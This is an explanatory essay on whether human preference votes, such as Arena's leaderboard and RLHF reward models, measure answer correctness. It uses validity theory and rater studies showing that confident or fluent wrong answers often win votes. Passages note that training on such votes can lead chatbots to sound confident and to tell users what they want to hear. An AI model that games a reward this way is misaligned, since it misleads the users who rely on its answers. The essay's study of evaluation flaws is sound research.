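# Human preference ratings as a proxy for correctness: construct validity and the persuasion confound

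## How pairwise votes become a score

In a human preference rating, a rater reads two AI answers to the same prompt and picks the one they like better. Each choice is a vote, and statistical methods combine many votes into a preference score for each model. AI companies cite these scores as evidence of how good their models are, and they train models on votes of the same kind. Both practices use preference as a proxy for quality, and often for correctness.

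People sometimes vote for the less accurate answer. In one vote on Arena, a public website where anyone can compare AI models, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The losing answer correctly said that the two hold different volumes. (The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter.) Surge AI, the company that published the example, thinks the rater chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident. Surge is guessing at the rater's reasons, and it has a commercial interest, since it sells ratings by paid experts and runs a rival leaderboard. But researchers without that interest have also seen users prefer less accurate answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small fact-check of only 12 responses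 with factual claims, which found two cases in which a user picked the option with the most mistakes.

Many votes do favor the correct answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built Arena, included an example in their conference slides in which one answer misreads the question, the other is correct and well organized, and the rater chooses the second. But we can't tell from the vote whether the rater chose it for its correctness or its organization.

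Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of choice to Arena votes and found that raters value accuracy more than any other attribute of an answer, though users differ widely in how much they care about it. An AI model graded the answers for accuracy, and the statistical model was constrained so that lower accuracy could never make an answer more appealing. Length, tables and other style features also affected votes. When one model scores above another, it is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from answers that are right more often and how much from answers that look right.

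### A vote on Arena

Most of the public evidence on this question comes from Arena. A rater types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The rater can keep chatting with the same pair before voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list four voting buttons: left better, right better, tie, and both bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

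Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count toward the rankings. A response can also identify its model by mentioning the maker, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or company.

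Raters can leave without voting. When they vote, they usually choose one answer over the other. In the 128,317 English-language comparisons that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, the left answer won 34%, the right answer won 35%, 17% were ties, and 15% were rated "both bad".

In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and since May those votes have also counted toward the scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they come with longer and harder prompts, and they introduced two new biases. Raters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

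The site has had several names. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced it under that name as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a graduation. The team formed a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

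Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on the platform by January 2024. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The votes now cover images, video and web design as well as text.

### From votes to points

A raw win rate would be a poor score, because it depends on the opponents a model happened to meet. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives every AI model one number, its strength β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

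P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times and A wins 64. The best-fitting difference in strength is the logarithm of A's odds of winning, ln(64/36) = 0.575. Leaderboards usually convert this to the scale used for chess ratings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the standard conversion, which multiplies strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds 1,500. A's lead becomes 0.575 × 173.7, or about 100 points. The 1,500 is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes, which few users would notice, while 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

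With many models, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This lets the leaderboard compare models that have rarely or never been paired. Such indirect comparisons can be accurate. In early Arena data, GPT-4-Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older GPT-4, which won 59% against Mixtral, an open model. Multiplying the two sets of odds, as the formula requires, gives GPT-4-Turbo a predicted win rate of 75% against Mixtral, which matches the actual rate that Chiang and colleagues published.

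Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates two ratings after every game, so its results depend on the order of play. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry strengths because they are better statistical estimates. The site pairs closely matched models more often because they are the hardest to rank, so the calculation gives each vote on those pairs less weight. Arena also adds terms to the calculation to adjust for formatting and length.

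Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. Arena converts these intervals into a "rank spread". For example, if two models are clearly ahead of a given model and four others have intervals that overlap with its own, its true rank could be from third to seventh.

More votes shrink these intervals, but they don't remove every kind of error. Suppose the rater clicks at random in one vote out of five. A's win rate falls from 64% to 61%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 79. Random clicking narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their order. A taste that raters share can change the order, because the formula uses only which answer won, not why. If raters lean toward answers that sound confident, every such vote raises the estimated strengths of confident-sounding models, and ten million more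 votes will only make the wrong number more precise.

People who run such sites acknowledge this. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, does not treat the preferred answer as objectively correct, only as better suited to that user's preferences. The slides by Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction the "ultimate end-to-end metric". By that measure, the cake-pan vote was valid because it recorded the user's satisfaction at the time, before they started baking.

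### Why ask for comparisons at all

One good reason to collect pairwise votes is that much of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key. A tester can run code or look up the solution to an exam question, but there is no official answer to "write my landlord a polite but firm letter". Chiang and colleagues add that fixed tests become less useful as their questions leak into the training data for new models. A site where users write the questions gets new ones every day.

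Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to database queries, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. A preference score is an average over whatever people chose to ask, so it depends a good deal on the mix of topics. When they used another AI model as judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama 2 on 97% of a sample of game-programming prompts but on only 53% of prompts asking for film recommendations.

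Unlike scoring answers out of 10, picking the better of two doesn't require a standard that stays the same across answers and raters, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argued for conversations with chatbots. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), an experiment on computer-generated gestures, raters who compared pairs agreed with each other more than raters who used a scale (a reliability of 0.77 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect) and finished each page about six seconds sooner. Judging gestures is very different from judging legal advice, so these numbers may not apply there.

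Stronger evidence comes from Arena itself. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. A "both bad" vote is the site's only absolute judgment, since it means that neither answer was good enough. The share of these votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, even among votes from the same person on the same pair. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The raters' comparisons had held steady even as they became harder to please, which helps anyone comparing models over time. However, a rater with a constant bias toward long answers would also produce steady comparisons.

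### Ranking models and training them

The first use of votes is to rank models. Developers, customers and journalists check a leaderboard to see which model is ahead, and companies test unreleased versions on Arena under code names before deciding what to publish. Misleading votes do limited damage here. They put a model a few places too high, and someone may choose it for the wrong reasons. Readers who want to correct for factual errors can now switch on an Arena ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks.

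The second use of the votes is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chen and colleagues trace to papers from 2017 and 2022, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers then train a separate reward model to predict the votes. The reward model takes a prompt and one answer and produces a number, r. It is trained to give the winning answer in each pair a higher number than the losing one. The usual formula for the chance that the first answer wins is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is Bradley–Terry applied to single answers instead of whole models. Next, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. If it has learned from the votes that confident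 answers win, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

Arena's votes come from unpaid volunteers, whom Chiang and colleagues expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Training data has more often come from much smaller groups of paid annotators. One early Anthropic training dataset came from 143 people, compared with about 90,000 on Arena at the time. Developers also hire specialists when ordinary annotators lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, reports that the staffing company Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and PhDs to grade answers. Surge AI also uses experts to rank models on its own leaderboard, where they grade answers in their own fields and may spend hours on one response.

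How much the choice of rater matters depends partly on how long raters spend on each comparison. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 Arena comparisons, taking three to five minutes over each and checking facts with a search engine. Arena's users agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The test was fairly easy, since each comparison set GPT-4-Turbo against a much weaker model.

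The two uses now overlap. Arena shares some of its votes with model developers, and in October 2026 it described training image models on five million votes, together with scores based on written criteria. One of those models, FLUX.2-dev, then rose to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard.

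## What would make a preference score a measure of correctness

Psychologists call a property they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained it in full. The central question was what accounts for the differences between people's test scores. The same question applies to a preference leaderboard, where model A may score above model B because it is right more often or because people like something else about its answers.

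A tester can often check easily whether a single answer is correct, by running the code or looking up the date. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "criterion" for a directly measurable property, such as accuracy on the questions in one algebra textbook. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct, which can only be measured indirectly. A chatbot's correctness across everything people ask is closer to a construct, because nobody can check all those answers.

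Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably solve textbook linear algebra too. The same result is much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

The validity of a preference score depends on what the score is used to claim. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. The same million votes can be excellent evidence that people like model A's answers but poor evidence that model A is more accurate.

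AI researchers often skip this step. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53% of the benchmark papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Arena does better than most on statistics, but its confidence intervals don't show what a score measures.

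### Why agreement among raters is not enough

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a person's height to explain the problem. Each measurement with a ruler is the true height plus an error. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. Suppose instead that the heights come from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height and men overstate it more. The average of a million profiles would be very precise but too high, and it would exaggerate the difference between men and women.

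*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives the standard distinction that random errors reduce a measure's reliability and systematic errors reduce its validity. Votes contain both kinds. Careless clicks are random errors, while a shared taste for confident answers is a systematic error because it always helps the same models.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. By these definitions, an Arena ranking is reliable if two groups of users rank the models in the same order, and there is evidence that it is valid if a fact-checker also produces that order. Agreement with the graduate students who re-judged Arena comparisons using a search engine falls between the two, because they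 checked facts but were still readers choosing between the same two texts.

People easily mistake reliability for validity because reliability is much easier to measure, but raters can agree with each other and all be wrong. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns against assuming that ratings are valid just because a diverse group of people, following clear rules, gave similar ones.

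### Kinds of evidence

A test has content validity when its questions are a fair sample of the domain its score is supposed to cover. Cronbach and Meehl describe defining that domain first and then sampling from it systematically, whereas Arena uses whatever prompts its visitors type. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just a greeting, and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry".

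This mix affects the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets.

Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that people already trust. For correctness, the natural choice is a verified label, which is a judgment from a source better than the rater, such as an answer key or a careful fact-check. Researchers sometimes do the reverse and check correctness scores against human preferences. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge's correctness scores agreed with human preferences in 41 of the 57 comparisons in which annotators preferred one answer. The paper reasonably concludes only that the AI judge tracks a kind of quality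 that people recognise. The result would be hard to interpret as a test of correctness, because either the judge or the human could be wrong in each of the 16 disagreements.

Cronbach and Meehl described the same difficulty with psychiatrists' ratings. If a test of rigidity gives a patient a low score but his psychiatrist rates him as rigid, the test may have failed, or the psychiatrist may have given too much weight to seeing the patient straighten a crooked desk blotter.

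They also pointed out that people can come to trust a new measure more than the one that first justified it. People originally accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, but they now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, have much the same standing in software. Code that fails a sound test is wrong, however much a rater liked it.

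Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If the models that win votes also do well on exams and fact-checks, the votes probably reflect correctness to some extent, but model size could also contribute to the correlation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for the abilities underlying a large set of benchmark results. The "abilities" that standard statistical methods extracted were often stand-ins for model size. Kearns did not study votes, but they could have the same problem. Larger models tend to be more accurate and also to write better, so preference scores would rise with accuracy even if raters noticed only the writing.

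Comparing individual answers is a stricter test than comparing whole models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of chatbots by Mehri and Eskenazi in which the system rankings matched perfectly, but agreement on individual judgments ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly even if many of the votes behind it are wrong. This helps people who only want the ranking, but not a developer who trains a reward model on the individual votes.

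The last kind, discriminant validity, requires that a score not track properties it isn't meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske give an example from 1920, when the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices had a correlation of 0.63, which seemed far too high to reflect a real relationship. He attributed it to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgment. A well-written answer may seem more accurate for the same reason. To expose such effects, Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which requires measuring at least two properties in at least two ways.

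Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". In their example, creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowing arithmetic, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. At least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is therefore irrelevant to creativity.

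One of the two kinds of measurement failure Messick identified is construct underrepresentation, in which a measure is too narrow and misses part of the construct. Votes have this fault because an error affects a vote only if the rater notices it. If an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist and nobody looks it up, the vote is the same as if the case were real.

A measure can also be too broad and respond to things outside the construct. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can push scores in either direction. Students who already know the passage in a reading test score too high, and some students score too low on a physics test full of difficult English. The persuasion confound, which mixes how convincing an answer is with how correct it is, is another example. It raises the scores of models that give appealing but wrong answers and lowers the scores of models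 that are right but terse.

### A two-term model of a vote

A simple formula shows how this can reverse a result. Take two answers, A and B, to the same question. Let Δc be the difference in correctness: 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let Δs be the difference in persuasive features such as confidence and formatting, in arbitrary units. Then:

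P(A preferred) = σ(a·Δc + b·Δs)

The function σ is the one from the Bradley–Terry model, and the weights a and b represent how strongly each difference influences raters. As an invented example, suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.8.

| Situation | Δc | Δs | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right, and A is more persuasive | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Only A is right, and both are equally persuasive | 1 | 0 | 62% |
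| Only A is right, but A is less persuasive | 1 | −1 | 43% |
| Both are right, and A is more persuasive | 0 | 1 | 69% |

In the third row the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and σ(−0.3) is 43%. The wrong answer wins, even though these raters care about correctness. With 10,000 votes the standard error is half a percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41.6% to 43.5%. The interval correctly describes what raters prefer, but anyone who reads it as a measure of correctness will be very confident in the wrong answer.

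A researcher also can't tell from votes alone why an answer won. In the second row, A gets 62% because it is correct. An answer with no advantage in correctness would get the same share if it were 0.625 units more persuasive, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs information from outside the votes, such as verified labels or pairs of answers written to differ in only one respect.

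The effect can be larger for whole models than for single answers, because persuasiveness can affect votes on every question, while correctness affects them only when one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose model X gets 80% of questions right, model Y gets 70%, and their mistakes are independent. On 62% of questions, both are right or both are wrong, so correctness can't decide the vote. If they are equally persuasive, X wins only 51.2% of votes and leads by about 9 rating points. If Y is one unit more persuasive on every question, X wins 32% and falls nearly 130 rating points behind.

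Real votes show a similar pattern. Jung and colleagues selected maths prompts with a definite answer and had two AI models grade the responses, keeping the 2,143 cases in which the graders agreed. Both responses were right in 67% of cases, and only one was right in 23%. When only one was right, raters picked it 74% of the time, though some of the other 26% may have been ties. When both were right, raters still picked a winner 56% of the time. That is about 800 votes choosing between two correct answers, and fewer than 500 comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the decisive votes on these maths problems are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at getting the answer.

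The formula simplifies by adding the two influences together and giving every rater the same weights. Weighted sums can predict preferences fairly well. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, simple linear models of separate quality scores predicted people's choices about as well as leading AI models did. But the weights must vary from case to case. The weight *a* will be large for a programmer who runs both pieces of code. It may be close to zero for a reader who can't check a claim about tax law, and the vote then depends on persuasive features.

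### From "people preferred A" to "A is more often correct"

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that researchers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence of validity but very little on which evidence to collect. He proposed writing out every inference between a score and the conclusion people draw from it, including the ones they usually leave unstated, and then testing the most doubtful.

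For a preference score, the argument needs at least five claims:

1. The vote records a real preference. This fails if raters click at random or choose between answers that hardly differ. When the prompt was only a greeting, Arena's users still picked a winner 79% of the time.
2. Other people would also prefer A. This fails if there are too few votes, or if the next group of raters has different tastes.
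3. Raters preferred A because it seemed more correct. This fails if they chose it for being shorter, friendlier or easier to read.
4. The answer that seemed more correct really was. This fails if raters can't check it. When Jung and colleagues looked at maths votes, they found wrong choices on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.
5. A's advantage extends to the questions that matter to whoever is reading the leaderboard. This fails if those questions differ from the ones raters asked.

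Kane calls two of these inferences generalization and extrapolation. Generalization extends a result from the observations someone made to others of the same kind. When a teacher says that John got 60 on a placement test, she assumes that the date and room made no difference. Extrapolation extends the result to a different kind of task, as when she concludes that John can use algebra in a calculus course. A leaderboard entry involves both, since it leaves out who voted, what they asked and when.

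Leaderboards give the most evidence for the claim that other people would also prefer A, because more votes and better statistics test it directly. Filtering out bad votes and ranking by topic help support the first and last claims. The evidence is weakest on why raters prefer A and whether they can tell what is correct, and more votes of the same kind can't test either.

A check that Cronbach and Meehl took from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen gets closer. Suppose coaching raises students' scores on an intelligence test. The test has some validity as a measure of intellectual ability if their schoolwork improves as well, but little if only their scores improve. The equivalent for AI is to train a model to win more votes and then see whether it also gets more answers right.

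### Is preference a proxy or the goal?

So far this argument has treated preference as a stand-in for correctness, but preference could itself be the thing worth measuring. People use chatbots to get answers that help them, and they have a good claim to judge what helps. Chiang and colleagues took roughly this view when they called human satisfaction the ultimate metric. Dietz and colleagues take a similar view of search systems, defining a valid automatic judge as one that agrees with human intuition and measures usefulness to real people.

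Validity theory allows this position. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when a test is a sample of the work itself, performance on it can be an end in itself. An employer who asks an applicant to type a letter is interested in the typing itself. Campbell and Fiske wrote that one tester's unwanted bias may be the trait another tester wants to measure. Messick's example is closest to chatbots. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American maths teachers call "mathematical power".

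A rater who prefers the clearer of two correct proofs has made no mistake. The 800 or so votes between correct maths answers may be useful evidence about which model explains things better, which matters because a correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. For a company choosing between two equally accurate versions of its chatbot, votes may be the best evidence available.

If the goal is to measure preference, votes directly support the claim that Arena's visitors preferred A's answers to B's. With information about the voters and their prompts, the votes can also support a prediction that similar people will prefer A for similar tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues argue more generally that an imperfect measure of a broad construct can still justify a narrower claim.

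Making preference a leaderboard's goal doesn't turn its votes into evidence that one model is more accurate or safer to rely on for medical advice, because those are claims about correctness. Even the claim that a model is more useful goes beyond the votes, because people often find out whether an answer was useful only after they have voted. For example, a voter may prefer a beautifully written letter to a landlord and later learn that it cites a law that doesn't apply.

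The view that preference is the goal is also hard to reconcile with raters' own priorities. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena's users value accuracy above any other attribute of an answer. If a user wants the correct answer and picks the wrong one by mistake, the vote is a poor measure even of that user's preference. The view is more convincing if preference means what people would choose once they knew which claims were false, but Arena's users vote without that knowledge.

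Some of this dispute is about values, which data can't settle. Jacobs and Wallach argued that researchers who seem to disagree about formulas for fairness often disagree about what "fairness" should mean. "Best model" is just as ambiguous, and people who publish rankings could reduce the confusion by stating which meaning they intend.

The case for preference is strongest for questions that have no correct answer. Even then, evaluators can do more than count votes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow methods from economists who survey people about the value of things nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. With no market price for comparison, these economists check whether the responses are consistent with each other. For example, support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one.

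Alexander and Kling gave six AI models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household on how to vote. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times, even when the policy would cost a family with an income of $75,000 as much as $3,000 a year. When asked separately for the most a somewhat richer family should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models passed every test of economic logic that the researchers could score. Passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct, and these two models valued cleaner water at about four and six times what people did.

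Researchers can test votes in the same way. If votes measure correctness, an answer should gain votes when someone fixes an error in it, and changing only its tone should make no difference.

Economists also ask whether a survey's format gives people a reason to answer truthfully, a property they call incentive compatibility. Alexander and Kling apply this idea to AI models by asking whether an evaluation rewards telling users what they want to hear. A preference vote does so whenever the user prefers the flattering answer to the true one.

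## How raters judge answers they cannot easily check

Raters have little reason to check the answers they vote on, because their vote counts the same whether or not they do. They can read two answers and form an impression in a minute or so, while checking the facts could take half an hour.

### The cost of checking

Suppose someone asks how to remove a water stain from an oak table, and two chatbots each reply with about ten factual claims. The rater may know a few of these already. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the rater knows where to look. For any other claim, the rater has to find a source, decide whether to trust it and compare it with the answer. At two minutes a claim, checking all 20 would take 40 minutes.

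Raters who are paid per task earn less per hour if they take time to check answers. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid raters £0.30 to score a pair of answers. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 84 seconds. A rater who spent ten minutes on each pair would have earned £1.80 an hour.

Raters rarely gain financially from even a short check. At £13 an hour, five minutes of a rater's time is worth about £1.08. If one check in ten changes the vote, each corrected vote costs the rater almost £11 in lost earnings, and the employer pays £0.30 per vote, right or wrong. Some researchers include time pressure in their experiments, as Wen and colleagues did in a 2024 study of RLHF.

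Arena's volunteers don't lose wages by checking an answer, but they gain from checking only if they need the answer. A student who plans to hand in a proof has a reason to check every line, unlike someone who asked just to see what would happen. Even people who need the answer can vote before they find out whether it is right, as the rater with the cake pans did.

The usual quality controls don't ensure that raters check the facts. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, hired only crowdworkers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each vote. Rules like these keep out people who click at random, but not people who read carefully and believe a false claim. Checking raters against each other can make the most accurate one look unreliable. If four people skim two answers and prefer the wrong one, a fifth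 who looks up the facts will disagree with the group.

### First impressions

Hosking and colleagues expected raters who don't check answers to choose based on qualities they can see at a glance, such as fluent or sophisticated writing. Psychologists have studied two effects that could lead these impressions to influence raters' beliefs about correctness.

The halo effect, which Thorndike saw in ratings of teachers' voices and intelligence, can influence how raters judge answers they cannot easily check. A clear opening paragraph may make a wrong date later in the answer look reliable, and a clumsy one may make raters doubt a date that is right.

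Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read or already familiar. Shana Carpenter and colleagues found something similar with lectures. Students who watched a speaker stand upright and talk smoothly without notes thought they had learned more than students whose speaker slumped and read haltingly, but both groups had learned about the same amount.

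Fluency is a sensible clue when people write the answers, because it is hard to write clearly about a subject you don't understand. It is a much weaker clue with language models, which write smoothly about almost anything. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues found language errors in only about 1% of the texts. When both answers are fluent, raters can't use fluency to choose between them, but it can make false claims in either one harder to notice.

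### Which errors lower a score

Hosking and colleagues tested which faults affect people's overall opinion of an answer. They collected 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written examples from the same datasets.

One group of raters marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

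- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, nobody had a list of errors in mind while giving overall scores.

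The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score:

score ≈ w₀ − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if raters found that kind of error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points by which that error lowers the score. The researchers used Lasso regression, a method that sets the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero.

Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight and by far the most obvious effect on quality. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content.

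Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. The regression can't distinguish the two, since other raters marked the errors and also had trouble identifying them. They agreed less on factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect) than on refusals (0.94). Unreliable error marks also make a regression underestimate the effect of errors, so people may care about facts more than the weights suggest.

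A follow-up experiment by the same team suggests that raters miss many factual errors. Crowdworkers found errors in 4.3% of answers that models had written in their normal style. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%. If that rate holds for the whole set, the crowdworkers caught about a fifth of the errors at best, and even fewer when the answers sounded assertive. The researchers had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 a pair, which at the median hourly rate allowed less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers expected raters to miss errors, which may have biased their own checks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

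### An answer to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also showed raters "distractors", which were answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These mainly tested whether raters were paying attention, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

The detailed error ratings were less reassuring. Raters correctly marked the distractors as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and correctly didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they were also more likely to say that a distractor contained factual errors or contradicted itself. Neither judgement should depend on the prompt, since a correct bread recipe is still accurate when it appears under a question about a leaking tap.

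The researchers suspect a reverse halo effect, in which raters first decided an answer was bad and then judged it more likely to contain errors. Some raters may instead have understood "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. For example, a summary of one news story can look false beside a different story. Under either explanation, the factuality rating partly measured something other than factual accuracy.

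Asking raters to look for errors seems to change their overall opinions. The raters who marked errors also gave quality scores, and these were more closely related to the errors than the scores from the group that had no checklist. The researchers concluded that the checklist had influenced the scores, but some of the difference could be a halo effect, because a rater who dislikes an answer may both mark more errors and give it a lower score.

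### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Wu and Aji planted errors in answers so that they would not have to find them. They chose 40 general questions that most people could understand, leaving out maths, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote several versions of the answer to each question. One was correct, others had factual errors ranging from one minor slip to about three serious mistakes, and others were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers read the answers and edited any that lacked the intended errors.

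Some of the serious errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

The 377 crowdworkers compared every version with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 pairs. Twenty "experts" also judged 200 of the pairs. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so they were well-educated readers and not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The ratings below use the chess scale, starting from 1,000:

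| Version of the answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts with grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd rated answers with several major errors above short correct answers and slightly above ungrammatical ones. The lead over short answers corresponds to 58% of votes, but some of it may be reasonable, since a longer answer can offer more help. The lead over ungrammatical answers corresponds to only 51% of votes, which is effectively a tie.

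The clearest comparison is between correct answers and answers of the same length with major errors. Counting ties as half a win, the crowd's ratings imply that the correct answer would win 59% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply 83%. The experts' figures are less certain because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. The experts also had trouble with smaller mistakes, rating long answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones.

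Crowdworkers and experts who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts took about two minutes over each pair. Wu and Aji don't report how long the crowdworkers took beyond the compulsory 20 seconds, so the experts may have done better because of their education, the time they spent, or both.

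Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helped when GPT-4 was the judge. In its overall ratings, GPT-4 had scored long answers with several minor errors above short correct answers, 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, the short correct answers scored higher, 1158 to 993.

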